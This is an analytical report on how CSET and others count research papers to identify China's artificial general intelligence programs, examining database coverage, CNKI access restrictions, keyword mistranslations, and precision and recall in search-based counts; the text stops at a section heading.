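# Using publication counts to identify China's artificial general intelligence programs

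## What the counts are meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most cognitive tasks about as well as people. Several Chinese institutes and companies say openly that they are trying to build it, and analysts outside China are trying to find out who is really working on it. One method is to gather research papers by Chinese scientists, pick out those related to AGI, and count them by where they came from. Most published work of this kind comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization that opened at Georgetown University in 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies.

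A count of this sort is a bibliometric indicator, which is a number computed from publication records, such as a total, a share or a rank, and used as a sign of something nobody can observe directly. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) lists 153 AGI-related publications for Peking University, more than for any other institution. Whether that total reflects the university's AGI research depends on where the analysts searched, which papers they excluded, and what they took a paper to be a sign of.

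### Plans and papers

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes a passage that lists the theory of "data-driven general artificial intelligence" among the plan's research targets, and argues that AGI has since gone from a distant prospect to an explicit state goal. The National People's Congress approved the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, one of the most authoritative documents the Chinese government produces, on 12 March 2026 (Harris 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). Part of one sentence in that plan commits the government to exploring paths toward developing AGI.

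Commentators disagree about how much this means. In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer describes the line as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That appears to conflict with the passage Johnson quotes, because both plans use the same Chinese term. A reader commenting on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* made this objection and added that the term may be closer to "general-purpose" AI than to AGI. The newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the wording as deliberately cautious, since it implies no near date and no confidence in any single technical route. It says Beijing is mainly interested in nearer-term uses of AI.

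So the plans are evidence that the Chinese state is willing to name AGI, or something like it, as a research direction, but they don't reliably show who is doing the research.

To identify AGI programs, analysts need evidence from closer to the laboratories, and papers are the obvious candidate. Work that might qualify goes on in universities, state institutes and companies; the scientists whose papers CSET collected for its 2023 study gave 370 different Chinese affiliations. Papers are public and dated, and they list authors, employers and often the funder. They also take more effort to produce than press releases. This seems to have mattered most to CSET, which set out in 2023 to test Chinese scientists' claims about AGI against their published research. CSET concedes that countries do not usually share strategic research, so publications may show only part of the work being done.

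### Five studies

William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou co-wrote all five of the relevant CSET studies. Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was previously the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert for open-source analysis of China, which uses publicly available material. Chang is CSET's senior specialist in Chinese science and technology, and Chou is a data scientist there. The other co-authors varied by subject.

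The series began with neuroscience. In *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied brain-inspired AI (AI that draws on how brains work), brain mapping, and brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. They reviewed policy, budgets, laboratories and scientific literature, and surveyed Chinese researchers. Some of the scientists involved thought this work might eventually lead to AGI, but Hannas and colleagues found no sign that a breakthrough was close.

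Two years later the group added mainstream machine learning and changed its target. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) reject the term AGI as too bound up with human intelligence. They use "general AI" instead, meaning broadly capable software that works on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether its abilities match, fall short of or exceed those of humans. The argument is reasonable enough as philosophy, but the broader definition lets more research into the counts, and a reader who sees "AGI" in a later table may have the stricter meaning in mind.

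The 2023 study covers what CSET calls cognitive AI, meaning attempts to reproduce human abilities such as reasoning, memory and common sense. CSET selected 850 papers by hand, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, and concluded from them that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

*Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) again covers brain-computer interfaces, this time alone. The team worked with analysts from the Department of War Studies at King's College London and identified 663 papers and 114 patents. They were looking for research on devices that might enhance healthy minds. Of the five studies, this is the only one with "bibliometric" in its title, and its subject is the furthest from AGI as most people understand it. The team counts brain-computer interfaces as one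 of three Chinese paths to advanced intelligence, along with machine learning and brain modeling, but expects practical uses well before any contribution to AGI.

In *China's Embodied AI* (December 2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues counted papers from January 2022 to September 2025 on embodied AI, which learns and acts through a physical or simulated body such as a robot's. They presented the field as a Chinese route to AGI, but admitted that it is hard to tell how much of this research will bring AGI nearer and how much will only make robots more useful.

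Although these studies share authors, each measured something different, so their totals cannot be meaningfully compared. The 2020 study drew on a machine-generated sample of 352 papers about brain-inspired AI. The 2023 and 2024 studies collected 850 and 663 publications, each on a different topic and under different rules.

### The watchboard

Hannas and colleagues wanted a standing system of surveillance more than a ranking. In 2020 they recommended that the United States set up a central body of open-source specialists, possibly outside the intelligence agencies, to follow Chinese AI. In 2022 they described a prototype, which they call a "watchboard". A watchboard tracks movement toward a defined end, while monitoring is observation without any particular expectation. Since nobody agrees on what that end is for general AI, they place their own project somewhere between the two.

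The prototype has a database of people, organizations and the links between them, such as joint papers. It also has a list of keywords in Chinese and English, including some scientists' names. The authors expected the list to settle at between 100 and 200 terms. Software periodically searches for these terms in the database, a large pool of scholarly records, news and the web. Matches produce alerts, and analysts who read Chinese decide which of them matter. The authors asked for a staff of about eleven to keep the system running.

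They give many reasons, and not all of them are hawkish. One is early warning. Another is that good data might prevent an overreaction like the American alarm over a Soviet "missile gap" around 1960, which had little basis. They also point out that China has run its own open-source network for following foreign science since 1958. And they admit that they didn't notice until 2021 that Wuhan had been growing into a center of AI research, with a large computing center and a project to build a general AI platform, because they had no system that would have detected it.

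This purpose should affect how one reads the numbers. A warning system can tolerate many false alarms because an analyst checks each alert and discards most of them. A published table gets no such review, so if stray papers inflate an institution's total, readers take the inflated total as a finding. The studies also demonstrate a method that their authors want a government to fund on a larger scale. CSET is open about this in its 2023 study, listing the demonstration among the study's goals and calling its own labor-intensive approach unsustainable without institutional support. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it does give the authors a reason to present open sources as a good instrument for the job.

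### The institutions that recur

A few names come up again and again in the studies, and some are easy to mix up.

- Peking University, in Beijing's Haidian district, has its own Institute for Artificial Intelligence and close ties to both of the newer Beijing institutes listed below.
- Tsinghua University, in the same district, works on brain-inspired chips, brain-computer interfaces and robotics as well as mainstream AI.
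- The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is a state body with many institutes under it. Its Institute of Automation (CASIA), which dates from 1956, does both conventional and brain-inspired AI.
- The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS) is the academy's university, and often has a separate line in the tables.
- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with state backing. Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher who came back from the University of California, Los Angeles, runs it.
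- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 and built Wudao 2.0, a large model that Hannas and colleagues compared to OpenAI's GPT-3.

BIGAI and BAAI have similar names but rather different ideas. According to a CSET profile, BIGAI chose not to pursue very large language models and prefers a "small data, big task" approach that draws on the study of the brain. Yet people move between these institutions or hold posts at several at once. In 2023, for instance, Huang Tiejun was both head of BAAI and vice dean of Peking University's AI institute. A paper by someone in that position can add to more than one institution's total.

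### What a count might support

Suppose a Chinese university has a high count of AGI-related papers. An analyst could take this as support for any of four claims, each stronger than the one before it:

1. People at the university write about AGI.
2. The university does research related to AGI.
3. It has the capacity to build advanced AI systems.
4. It is making progress toward AGI.

A search for the term comes close to measuring whether people write about AGI, so a count can more or less establish that they do. But writing about AGI takes little effort. In the 2023 collection, 61 papers discuss AGI in general without addressing any specific problem or ability. Once a term appears in state plans, scientists presumably also have some incentive to put it in their papers.

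It is harder to determine whether a university does related research, because somebody has to decide what is related, and that requires a view about how AGI will come about. CSET assumed in 2023 that the path runs through modeling human cognition, but acknowledged that this might not be the quickest or most likely way. It also included work that leads to AGI "by design or default", so a team could enter the collection with a paper on robot navigation or machine recognition of emotion without having any interest in AGI. A count of such papers may well describe a field of research, but it is weak evidence of the intent that the word "program" implies.

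Xiamen University shows how easily publishing on AGI can be mistaken for having an AGI program. A project there to build an artificial brain ended in 2011. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues found that people at the university had continued to publish on AGI themes, and that it had a newly strengthened AI institute with ties to large companies. They did not find what they call a "hot" AGI research program, but thought this was probably "a distinction without a difference" because the university was moving back toward such research. Ignoring that distinction may be acceptable for a watchboard, but not for identifying which institutions have AGI programs.

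Capacity depends on chips, money, data and engineers, which papers reflect only indirectly. An appendix to the 2022 study lists possible warning signs, many of them unrelated to publishing, such as larger budgets, concentrations of computing power, new buildings and specialists hired from abroad. It also lists the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research. If a group stops publishing because its work has become sensitive, its publication count falls even though analysts should be more concerned about it.

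Measuring progress requires a scale, and Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there were no metrics for it and no precedents. They wanted to find out "who in China is taking what steps toward general AI", based on open statements and other common measures. They said they were not yet trying to measure progress quantitatively, although they expected this to change. Read strictly, that limits them to the two weaker claims on the list.

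The later wording is not always so careful. In its summary of the 2023 study, CSET reports that China "is actively researching general AI", but in the heading over the same finding in the body, it describes China as "moving toward general AI". CSET may not have intended any difference in meaning. But 850 papers on suitable topics are evidence of research, and showing that the research is making progress would require other evidence, such as tests of what the resulting systems can do.

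## Which databases are searched, and what they leave out

A paper adds to an institution's count only if it is in a database the analysts search. For the 2022 and 2023 studies, CSET mainly searched its own "merged corpus", which combined publication records from six sources. Most of the six have since shut down or dropped out, so anyone who repeats the searches today will search a different set of papers.

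| Source | What it covers | What has become of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Digital Science's commercial index, which links papers to grants and patents | No longer a source |
| Web of Science | Clarivate's selective commercial index of journals and conference proceedings, mostly in English | No longer a source |
| Microsoft Academic Graph | Records that Microsoft's software gathered from across the web | Microsoft retired it at the end of 2021 |
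| CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure) | Chinese journals, theses and conference papers | No longer a source |
| arXiv | Papers that authors post themselves, often before peer review | Still a source |
| Papers With Code | Machine-learning papers, matched with their software | Meta closed the site in 2025, but it is still on the list of sources |

The current list comes from the *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET project that builds public tools on the corpus. The newer sources are Semantic Scholar, The Lens (a commercial index that also tracks which papers patents cite) and OpenAlex (an open database that replaced Microsoft's). The corpus now holds more than 280 million articles.

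Microsoft closed its database before either study appeared. The 2023 study covers papers up to the end of 2022, so it can't have used Microsoft's records for the last year. But besides the merged corpus, CSET searched CNKI directly through Georgetown University's library, along with the open web and some collections of Chinese journal records it had built itself.

### Merging the records

The same paper often appears in several databases, so counting every record would credit its authors' institutions more than once. According to ETO's description of the current procedure, software first removes accents, numbers, punctuation and spaces from each title and abstract, leaving only letters. It then treats two records as one article if they match on at least two of these four: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers give a paper). One match is enough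 if the records also have the same year or the same authors' last names. The software also merges records from the same year if their titles and abstracts are almost identical.

This matching works less well across languages. If one database lists a paper's title in Chinese and another lists it in English, the titles won't match, and the authors' names may not either, since one may be in Chinese characters and the other in the Latin alphabet. The match then depends on the DOI and the references, which some records lack. ETO acknowledges this problem. A purely automatic count could therefore credit an institute twice for papers that appear in both Chinese and English databases, though people who check the papers by hand, as CSET did in 2023, should notice most of the repeats.

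### Language and venue

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues wrote that nobody can track Chinese science without Chinese-language sources. Their own experience supports this, since they noticed Wuhan's universities when they ranked organizations by the number of AI articles in CNKI's journals. In 2020 Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second with 1,249 articles, behind the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 1,316, and two other Wuhan universities made the top 20. Peking University's highest-ranked school was sixth, with 795.

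In the 2023 collection, which mixes Chinese and English papers, Peking University leads and no Wuhan institution is among the top twelve. Language can't fully explain the difference from the earlier CNKI ranking, because that ranking covered all kinds of AI articles, including routine applications, while CSET chose the 2023 papers by hand for their relevance to AGI. Wuhan's School of Information Management is also best known for library and information science, so its high rank may have little to do with AGI. Still, the CNKI ranking gave the analysts a reason to look at Wuhan.

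CSET found English-language papers the hardest part of the search because it had to work out the authors' Chinese names and affiliations. It took some of these papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, but only had the resources to cover 2021 and 2022. It also drew on two English-language journals published in China, one of which changed its name.

Those two journals have ties to institutions in CSET's table. The automation institute CASIA, which publishes *Machine Intelligence Research*, is second, one paper behind Peking University. Zhejiang University, whose journal series used to include the other journal, is fifth. The table doesn't show how many of their papers came from these journals, but academics often publish in their own institution's journals, an advantage that institutes with no journal on the list didn't have.

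Companies also publish through other channels. A laboratory may describe a new model in a technical report and post it to arXiv, which the merged corpus includes, or only to its own website, which the corpus leaves out. Some companies also publish heavily in Chinese periodicals. East View's *Rapid Developments in AI Research*, a 2021 leaflet from the firm that distributes CNKI in the United States, credits authors at Tencent with more than 3,700 articles on AI and says that three of the five most prolific authors on the subject worked there. None of the top twelve institutions in CSET's 2023 table is a company. Tencent's total may reflect how much its staff write for magazines and trade journals more than how much research they do, but the difference shows how much the choice of database can change which institutions appear.

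### What happened to CNKI

CNKI is the closest thing to a complete record of Chinese academic publishing. East View's *China Academic Journals* reports that CNKI's journal database holds over 60 million articles from 99.9 percent of the academic journals published in mainland China. East View sells the database, but Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) also gives an estimate that CNKI covers more than 90 percent of the country's scholarly publications.

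In June 2022 China's internet regulator began investigating CNKI for holding "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies, according to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. The regulator imposed new requirements in March 2023. From 1 April 2023, foreign users could no longer download the full text of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, which librarians complained about in the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). CDL's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension*, a notice to Californian university libraries, described the measure as an audit under Chinese laws on sending data abroad.

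There may have been another motive. Taipei Times (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had alarmed senior officials in Beijing. If the report is right, research of the kind described here contributed to the loss of access to the data it depends on.

By April 2024, foreign subscribers could again download theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023). Patents weren't on the list of restored databases. Journals remain open to subscribers. The National Diet Library's *中国の雑誌記事・論文の探し方* (updated September 2026), a Japanese guide to finding Chinese articles, says that anyone can search CNKI for free and that readers can see the full text of journal articles at the library.

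Researchers with the right library access can still read Chinese papers one at a time, but CSET appears to have lost the bulk supply of records that its software could search together with its other sources. ETO says that earlier versions of the corpus had better coverage of journals based in China, but that it and many other organizations outside the country can no longer access these sources. It advises "particular caution" with any figures about Chinese organizations, funders or authors.

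ETO reports that Japanese is the most common title language in its corpus after English, at 5 percent. Chinese titles can't exceed that share, so there are at most about 14 million of them, while CNKI's journals contain 60 million articles. The comparison is rough, because the corpus may list some Chinese articles only under an English title. But even with a generous allowance for that, most of what Chinese journals publish seems to be missing from the corpus.

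Using ETO's labels to find AI papers also leaves some out, because the software that applies the AI label runs only on articles from 2010 onward that have an English title or abstract. An article in the corpus with neither doesn't count as AI research, even if it comes from the right institute and is entirely about AGI. ETO says translating everything would cost too much. The 2022 and 2023 studies avoided this problem by searching for keywords in both English and Chinese, but Chinese keywords are of little use if the Chinese records are no longer in the corpus.

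### Theses

CSET couldn't read any Chinese theses or dissertations for its 2023 study because Georgetown's library didn't subscribe to them, not because of the April 2023 restrictions.

Leaving out theses could matter a good deal. CSET thought, judging by the titles, that theses might contain a higher proportion of relevant work than journals did. In 2021 East View counted about 27,000 theses and dissertations on AI in CNKI, or roughly one for every six journal articles. A thesis can also show what a research group is training its students to do, sometimes in more detail than a short paper.

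Adding theses would change the ranking of institutions as well as the total. Only institutions that award degrees produce theses, so the counts for universities would rise, while those for companies and most independent institutes would stay the same. Theses are available abroad again, so a new study could include them for the price of a subscription.

### Silence

Some research never reaches any database. ETO says that military and commercial work in particular may never be made public or even written up, and that it cannot know how much of this work exists. Analysts can look for signs that work has moved out of public view. The 2022 list of warning signs by Hannas and colleagues includes "black" AI programs and the "disappearance" of researchers and lines of research.

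In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded, correctly, that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Flyorov knew who should have been publishing and could check the journals they would have used. An analyst who relies on the current merged corpus often can't check the journals where researchers would publish, at least for work in Chinese.

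Most disappearances also have ordinary explanations. Xiamen University's artificial-brain project disappeared from a 2017 survey of AGI projects, apparently because its leader had retired. A scientist may take a job elsewhere, or a database may spell a name differently. New papers are slow to appear, and ETO warns that the latest two years of the corpus may be substantially incomplete. CNKI also removes papers for reasons unrelated to secrecy. MLex's *China's largest academic database bars AI authors, igniting debate over copyright* (2026) reports that by July 2026 CNKI had begun deleting papers that named AI systems such as DeepSeek as authors.

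If the counts for hundreds of Chinese institutions fall in the same year, the most likely cause is a change in the database. If a single group stops publishing while neighboring groups publish as before, and its members still hold their posts, secrecy becomes more plausible. Even then, an analyst would want other evidence, such as new buildings or unusual purchases, because the group might be busy developing a product.

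Outside attention can also reduce what is publicly available. An endnote to the 2022 study warns analysts to be careful in their online searches because of "the potential for data removal". The 2023 restrictions look like an example, although they closed whole categories of documents and are not evidence that officials withdrew particular AGI papers. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes the result as a "curated" body of information, in which many sources stay open because they serve a political interest. If that is true of AGI, the remaining papers could just as well overstate China's effort as understate it.

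CSET researchers argued in Time in 2023 that cutting off data would lead foreign analysts to assume the worst about China. The 2023 study makes the same case against hiding research and adds that rivals will turn to spying. The CSET researchers had an obvious interest in keeping the databases open, but their argument is also a reason for caution in using the disappearance of papers as an indicator. If publishing on AGI is evidence of a program, and ceasing to publish is evidence of a secret one, then an institution cannot clear itself through what it publishes or withholds.

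### Sanctions and conferences

Access has also been tightening on the American side. On 23 March 2026, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, issued a handbook that appeared to ban anyone affiliated with an organization in a broad US sanctions database. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the database included dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

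The ban lasted four days. On 27 March the organizers apologized and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*). NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals", a narrower group with whom American organizations may not deal, and their affiliates. NeurIPS (2026) describes this as the same policy as in earlier years. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on another American list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, since 2025, which restricts exports to it but doesn't stop it from publishing.

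The reaction in China may outlast the rule. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential body with government ties, stopped funding travel to the conference. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, it said it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assesses applications for research funding, and would instead support conferences that "respect the rights of Chinese scholars." When that article appeared, it was unclear whether the association would change its mind after the apology.

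It is too early to tell whether Chinese scientists have taken their work elsewhere. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and the databases will take a year or two to catch up. If some of the work moves to Chinese conferences and journals, much of it will appear in publications the merged corpus no longer covers, and the counts for the scientists' institutions will fall even if their research continues unchanged.

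## Matching papers by keyword

The simplest way to count papers in a database is to search by keyword. Software looks for a phrase in each record's title and abstract, and sometimes in the authors' keywords or the full text. Every record that contains the phrase is a hit. Analysts usually search for many phrases at once, and a paper that contains several of them still counts as one hit. They then group the hits by the authors' institutions to get a count for each institution.

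Small choices in how the software matches keywords can change the result a lot. If it ignores capital letters and word boundaries, a search for "AGI" returns every paper that contains the word "imaging". Matching whole words solves this in English. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the software matches strings of characters, and a short string may turn up inside longer words with other meanings. The result also depends on which parts of the record the software searches. BIGAI's Chinese name contains 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), the usual Chinese phrase for AGI. If the search covers authors' addresses, it counts every paper from BIGAI as an AGI paper, whatever the paper is about.

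### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese phrase for "artificial general intelligence" is 通用人工智能. Its last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Chinese authors use the phrase both for AI that would match people at most tasks and for AI that is merely useful for many tasks.

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues argued for translating 通用人工智能 as "general AI", partly because of its word order. In the English phrase "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes "intelligence", which suggests the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure in people. In the Chinese term, "general" (通用) comes before "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) as a whole, so the AI has to be general but needn't resemble a human mind. They add that a version with the English word order, 人工通用智能, is much rarer, and that the hundreds of Chinese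 documents they examined support the broader meaning.

The word order is probably weaker evidence than Hannas and colleagues suggest. Chinese scientists normally use the same phrase when discussing human-level AGI, and Hannas and colleagues accept "artificial general intelligence" as a recognized translation of it. The statements they collected from Chinese scientists also vary in ambition. Xu Bo, the director of CASIA, called general AI a long-standing dream of the technology world, while the AI safety advocate Zeng Yi said only that "a certain general ability" might help a system cope with situations it wasn't designed for.

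The meaning may also have changed. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that it was safe to read the term as general-purpose AI when the government used it in 2017, but not in the 2026 Five-Year Plan. The plan calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能 and, in the next sentence, for developing 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models"). If both phrases meant general-purpose AI, there would be little reason to list them separately. This is a good argument that the drafters had two things in mind, but it doesn't establish that one of them was human-level AI.

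Johnson thinks the term already meant AGI in 2017, but also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, which contradicts the passage Johnson quotes from the 2017 plan. Some of Johnson's later examples fit the looser meaning, general-purpose AI, at least as well. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that drew more than 120 companies. A contest that size to find applications sounds more like general-purpose AI than an attempt to match the human mind, but a contestant's paper could easily contain the same six characters as a paper on how to build AGI.

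Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, has his own definition of AGI. Hannas and colleagues quote him describing the goal as agents that can perceive, learn, decide, act and cooperate socially on their own, in keeping with human emotions and morals. In a television interview transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he calls AGI "a big mathematical space" in which an agent gradually grows up. His example is Tong Tong, a simulated child that BIGAI first placed in a small room with toys on a table. BIGAI later gave it an apartment, a family and a kindergarten, and eventually a simulated town. Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, and says most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money and attract attention.

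Zhu has an institute to promote, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the companies. But if he is right, many company papers that mention AGI have little to do with it, while a study of a simulated child doing housework is AGI research even if its abstract doesn't use the term. A keyword search would include the company papers and might miss the study.

People who mean AGI don't always use the standard phrase, 通用人工智能, so a search for that exact phrase misses some references to AGI. Chinese military academics have written 强人工智能, literally "strong AI", which Hannas and colleagues translate as AGI. Alibaba's research academy stated its goal as 通用性的人工智能, which has two extra characters in the middle.

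### The 2022 keyword list

One way around this is to search for more terms. Hannas and colleagues compiled a list of terms from their reading on AI and AGI and published it as an appendix to the 2022 study. Its 156 entries, most in both English and Chinese, fall into roughly seven kinds.

| Kind of term | Examples from the list | Who else uses such terms |
|---|---|---|
| Names for the goal | artificial general intelligence, strong AI, superintelligence | Philosophers and policy writers |
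| Particular AGI projects | OpenCog, MicroPSI, Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System | Hardly anyone |
| Worries about advanced AI | hard takeoff, perverse instantiation, control problem | Engineers, in the case of "control problem" |
| Psychology and neuroscience | episodic memory, object permanence, executive control | Psychologists and doctors |
| Machine-learning methods | transfer learning, active learning, anomaly detection | Most AI researchers |
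| Speculation about brains | mind uploading, brain transplant, brain in a vat | Philosophers and critics of science fiction |
| Everyday words | parameter, awareness, imagination, mirror | Everyone |

The rare terms are the most informative. A paper that mentions OpenCog, a software project meant to lead to AGI, is very likely about AGI, but few papers mention it. "Parameter" appears in papers from every quantitative science, so it doesn't help identify papers about AGI, or even about AI.

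"Transfer learning" means reusing what a model learned from one task to help with another. There is a sound reason to include the term, since a general AI would presumably have to be good at this, but it is also a routine technique for tasks such as sorting medical scans. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, found 57,058 publications since 2000 in Scopus, a large commercial index, that used the phrase. A separate CSET team, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, included it in a list of terms for finding AI research of any kind. At least five other terms appear on both lists, including "active learning" and "knowledge representation". Terms used to find all kinds of AI research can't do much to help pick out work on general AI.

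Some entries are simply mistakes, which anyone with a Chinese dictionary can check:

- In writing about AGI, "RSI" normally stands for recursive self-improvement, where an AI system makes itself more capable. The list expands it as "relative strength index", which stock traders use to judge whether a share has risen or fallen too fast, and translates that into Chinese.
- "Architecture search" means automatically looking for a good design for a neural network. The Chinese entry, 建筑搜索, uses the word for buildings. Elsewhere on the list, "cognitive architecture" has the right word, 架构.
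- "Intelligence explosion", the idea that self-improving AI might advance very suddenly, becomes 知识爆炸, "knowledge explosion", an expression for the rapid growth of human knowledge.
- "Awareness" and "consciousness" both become 意识. The same word appears in ordinary phrases such as 安全意识, "safety awareness", so it would bring in papers on training factory workers.
- "Embodiment" becomes 体现, an everyday verb meaning "to reflect" or "to show". The term in embodied AI is 具身.
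- "Long-term knowledge" becomes 长知识, which most Chinese readers would take to mean "to learn something new".

The mistranslations 体现 and 意识 are such common words that searching for them would return many irrelevant papers. A search for 建筑搜索 would find almost nothing, so it would miss work on designing neural networks without anyone noticing. Even a correct translation can miss papers if the term has more than one. The list has 递归自我完善 for recursive self-improvement, while Qian gives 递归自我改进, and a search for either phrase misses papers that use only the other.

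This may not have affected the published figures. Hannas and colleagues called the lists a "first attempt", said they were still trying to make them neither too wide nor too narrow, and invited experts to help. To collect data from Chinese journals, they used only a subset of terms they judged applicable "with high certainty". Their search for AGI papers at Xiamen University used about half a dozen terms from the earlier project there, plus expressions for AGI itself. The full list was for the watchboard, where analysts check every alert. But the endnote about the subset doesn't list its terms, so nobody outside the project can repeat the journal search or check whether it included "awareness".

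The list also omits "brain-inspired", although Hannas and colleagues treat brain-inspired AI as one of China's three paths, and it omits "large language model", "multimodal" and "world model". The study came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and Chinese researchers' ideas about the route to AGI have since changed. By Qian's account, many now expect to reach AGI with systems that handle images and sound as well as text, with world models (which predict how the surroundings will respond to an action), and with robots. Of these, the list covers only robots, under the mistranslated "embodiment".

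ETO's *New features* calls keyword search "brittle" because an analyst may overlook an important term or researchers may change the words they use. Hannas and colleagues expected to keep revising their keyword list and were experimenting with software to suggest new terms.

Schoeberl and colleagues describe a method that avoids most translation errors. CSET researchers began with a few obvious terms such as "machine learning", looked for other terms in the same papers, and kept those that appeared mainly in relevant papers. They did this separately in each language, so the Chinese terms came from Chinese papers rather than a dictionary. This produced 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones. The work was slow, and the terms still date from 2019 and 2020.

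### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of the hits that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. With both numbers, an analyst can estimate how many relevant papers there really are:

relevant papers = hits × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a search for AGI papers returns 600 hits. If precision is 0.5, half of the hits are relevant, so the search has found 300 relevant papers. If recall is 0.3, those 300 are only 30 percent of all relevant papers, so 1,000 exist. The raw count of 600 therefore overstates how many relevant papers the search found and understates how many exist.

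Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone can read a random sample of the hits. Recall is harder because it depends on papers the search didn't find. The usual solution is to take a set of relevant papers from another source and count how many the search finds. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) reports both tests for a list of AI phrases. Of 100 randomly chosen hits, 17 were false alarms, for a precision of about 0.83. Of 100 papers that arXiv had filed under its AI categories, the search missed 12, which implies a recall of 0.88 for such papers.

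Samples of 100 leave a lot of room for error. If the analyst in the invented example had estimated recall from 100 papers and found that the search caught 30, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.39 because of sampling error alone. Instead of 1,000 relevant papers, the estimate would be a range from about 770 to 1,430, even if the precision were exactly right.

CSET's own keywords did worse. Schoeberl and colleagues tested them in 2023 on 1.45 million papers from arXiv, where authors label their papers by subject and volunteer editors check the labels. Precision was 79 percent and recall 62 percent. The keywords also matched only half of the papers from 13 leading AI conferences, although nearly all of those papers are presumably about AI. Titles and abstracts of technical papers often contain only obscure terms, and authors writing for other specialists don't need to say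 that the subject is artificial intelligence.

Bianchini and colleagues got almost the same figures, 79.4 and 62.1 percent, with a different list, of 203 keywords. They used a language model to classify the full text of about 120,000 papers whose authors had acknowledged using supercomputers, and treated its classifications as correct. The keywords flagged 10,946 papers as AI research and the model flagged 14,004, but only 8,692 papers were on both lists. The keyword total was only 22 percent too low, even though the search had missed 38 percent of the AI papers, because 2,254 false positives made up for some of the missing ones.

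All these tests were for AI in general, where relevant papers are plentiful. Precision tends to fall when the target is narrower. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the target was papers with data on the density of silicate glass. Of the top 100 results, 8 were relevant in Google Scholar, 6 in Scopus and 1 in Web of Science. A search for AGI papers should do better, because finding a topic is easier than finding a particular kind of data. But AGI is a small and disputed part of AI, so there is no good reason to assume that the 79 percent figure applies to it.

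Keyword matching can also distort rankings, and the formula can't correct this unless the analyst knows the recall for each institution. If two universities publish the same amount of relevant work, but only researchers at University A tend to use the fashionable terms, a keyword count can rank University A above University B.

| | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers | 200 | 200 |
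| Recall | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Relevant papers found | 120 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hits | 240 | 80 |

University A appears to do three times as much AGI research as University B. An analyst who tests the search on both universities together will calculate a recall of 0.4, because the search found 160 of the 400 relevant papers. Using that recall in the formula gives an estimate of 300 papers for University A and 100 for University B. These estimates add up to the correct total of 400, but the ranking is still as wrong as it was before the correction.

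Real institutions probably differ in this way, because they publish in different languages and have different reasons to mention AGI. An analyst could measure recall for each one by reading a random sample of all its papers, whether or not they contain a keyword. But if 2 percent of a university's papers are relevant, a sample of 500 will contain only about ten relevant ones, which is too few for a useful estimate. Testing a dozen universities properly would mean reading many thousands of papers.

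### Research that avoids the words

Qian gives two examples of Chinese organizations that seem to be working on self-improving AI but don't describe it that way.

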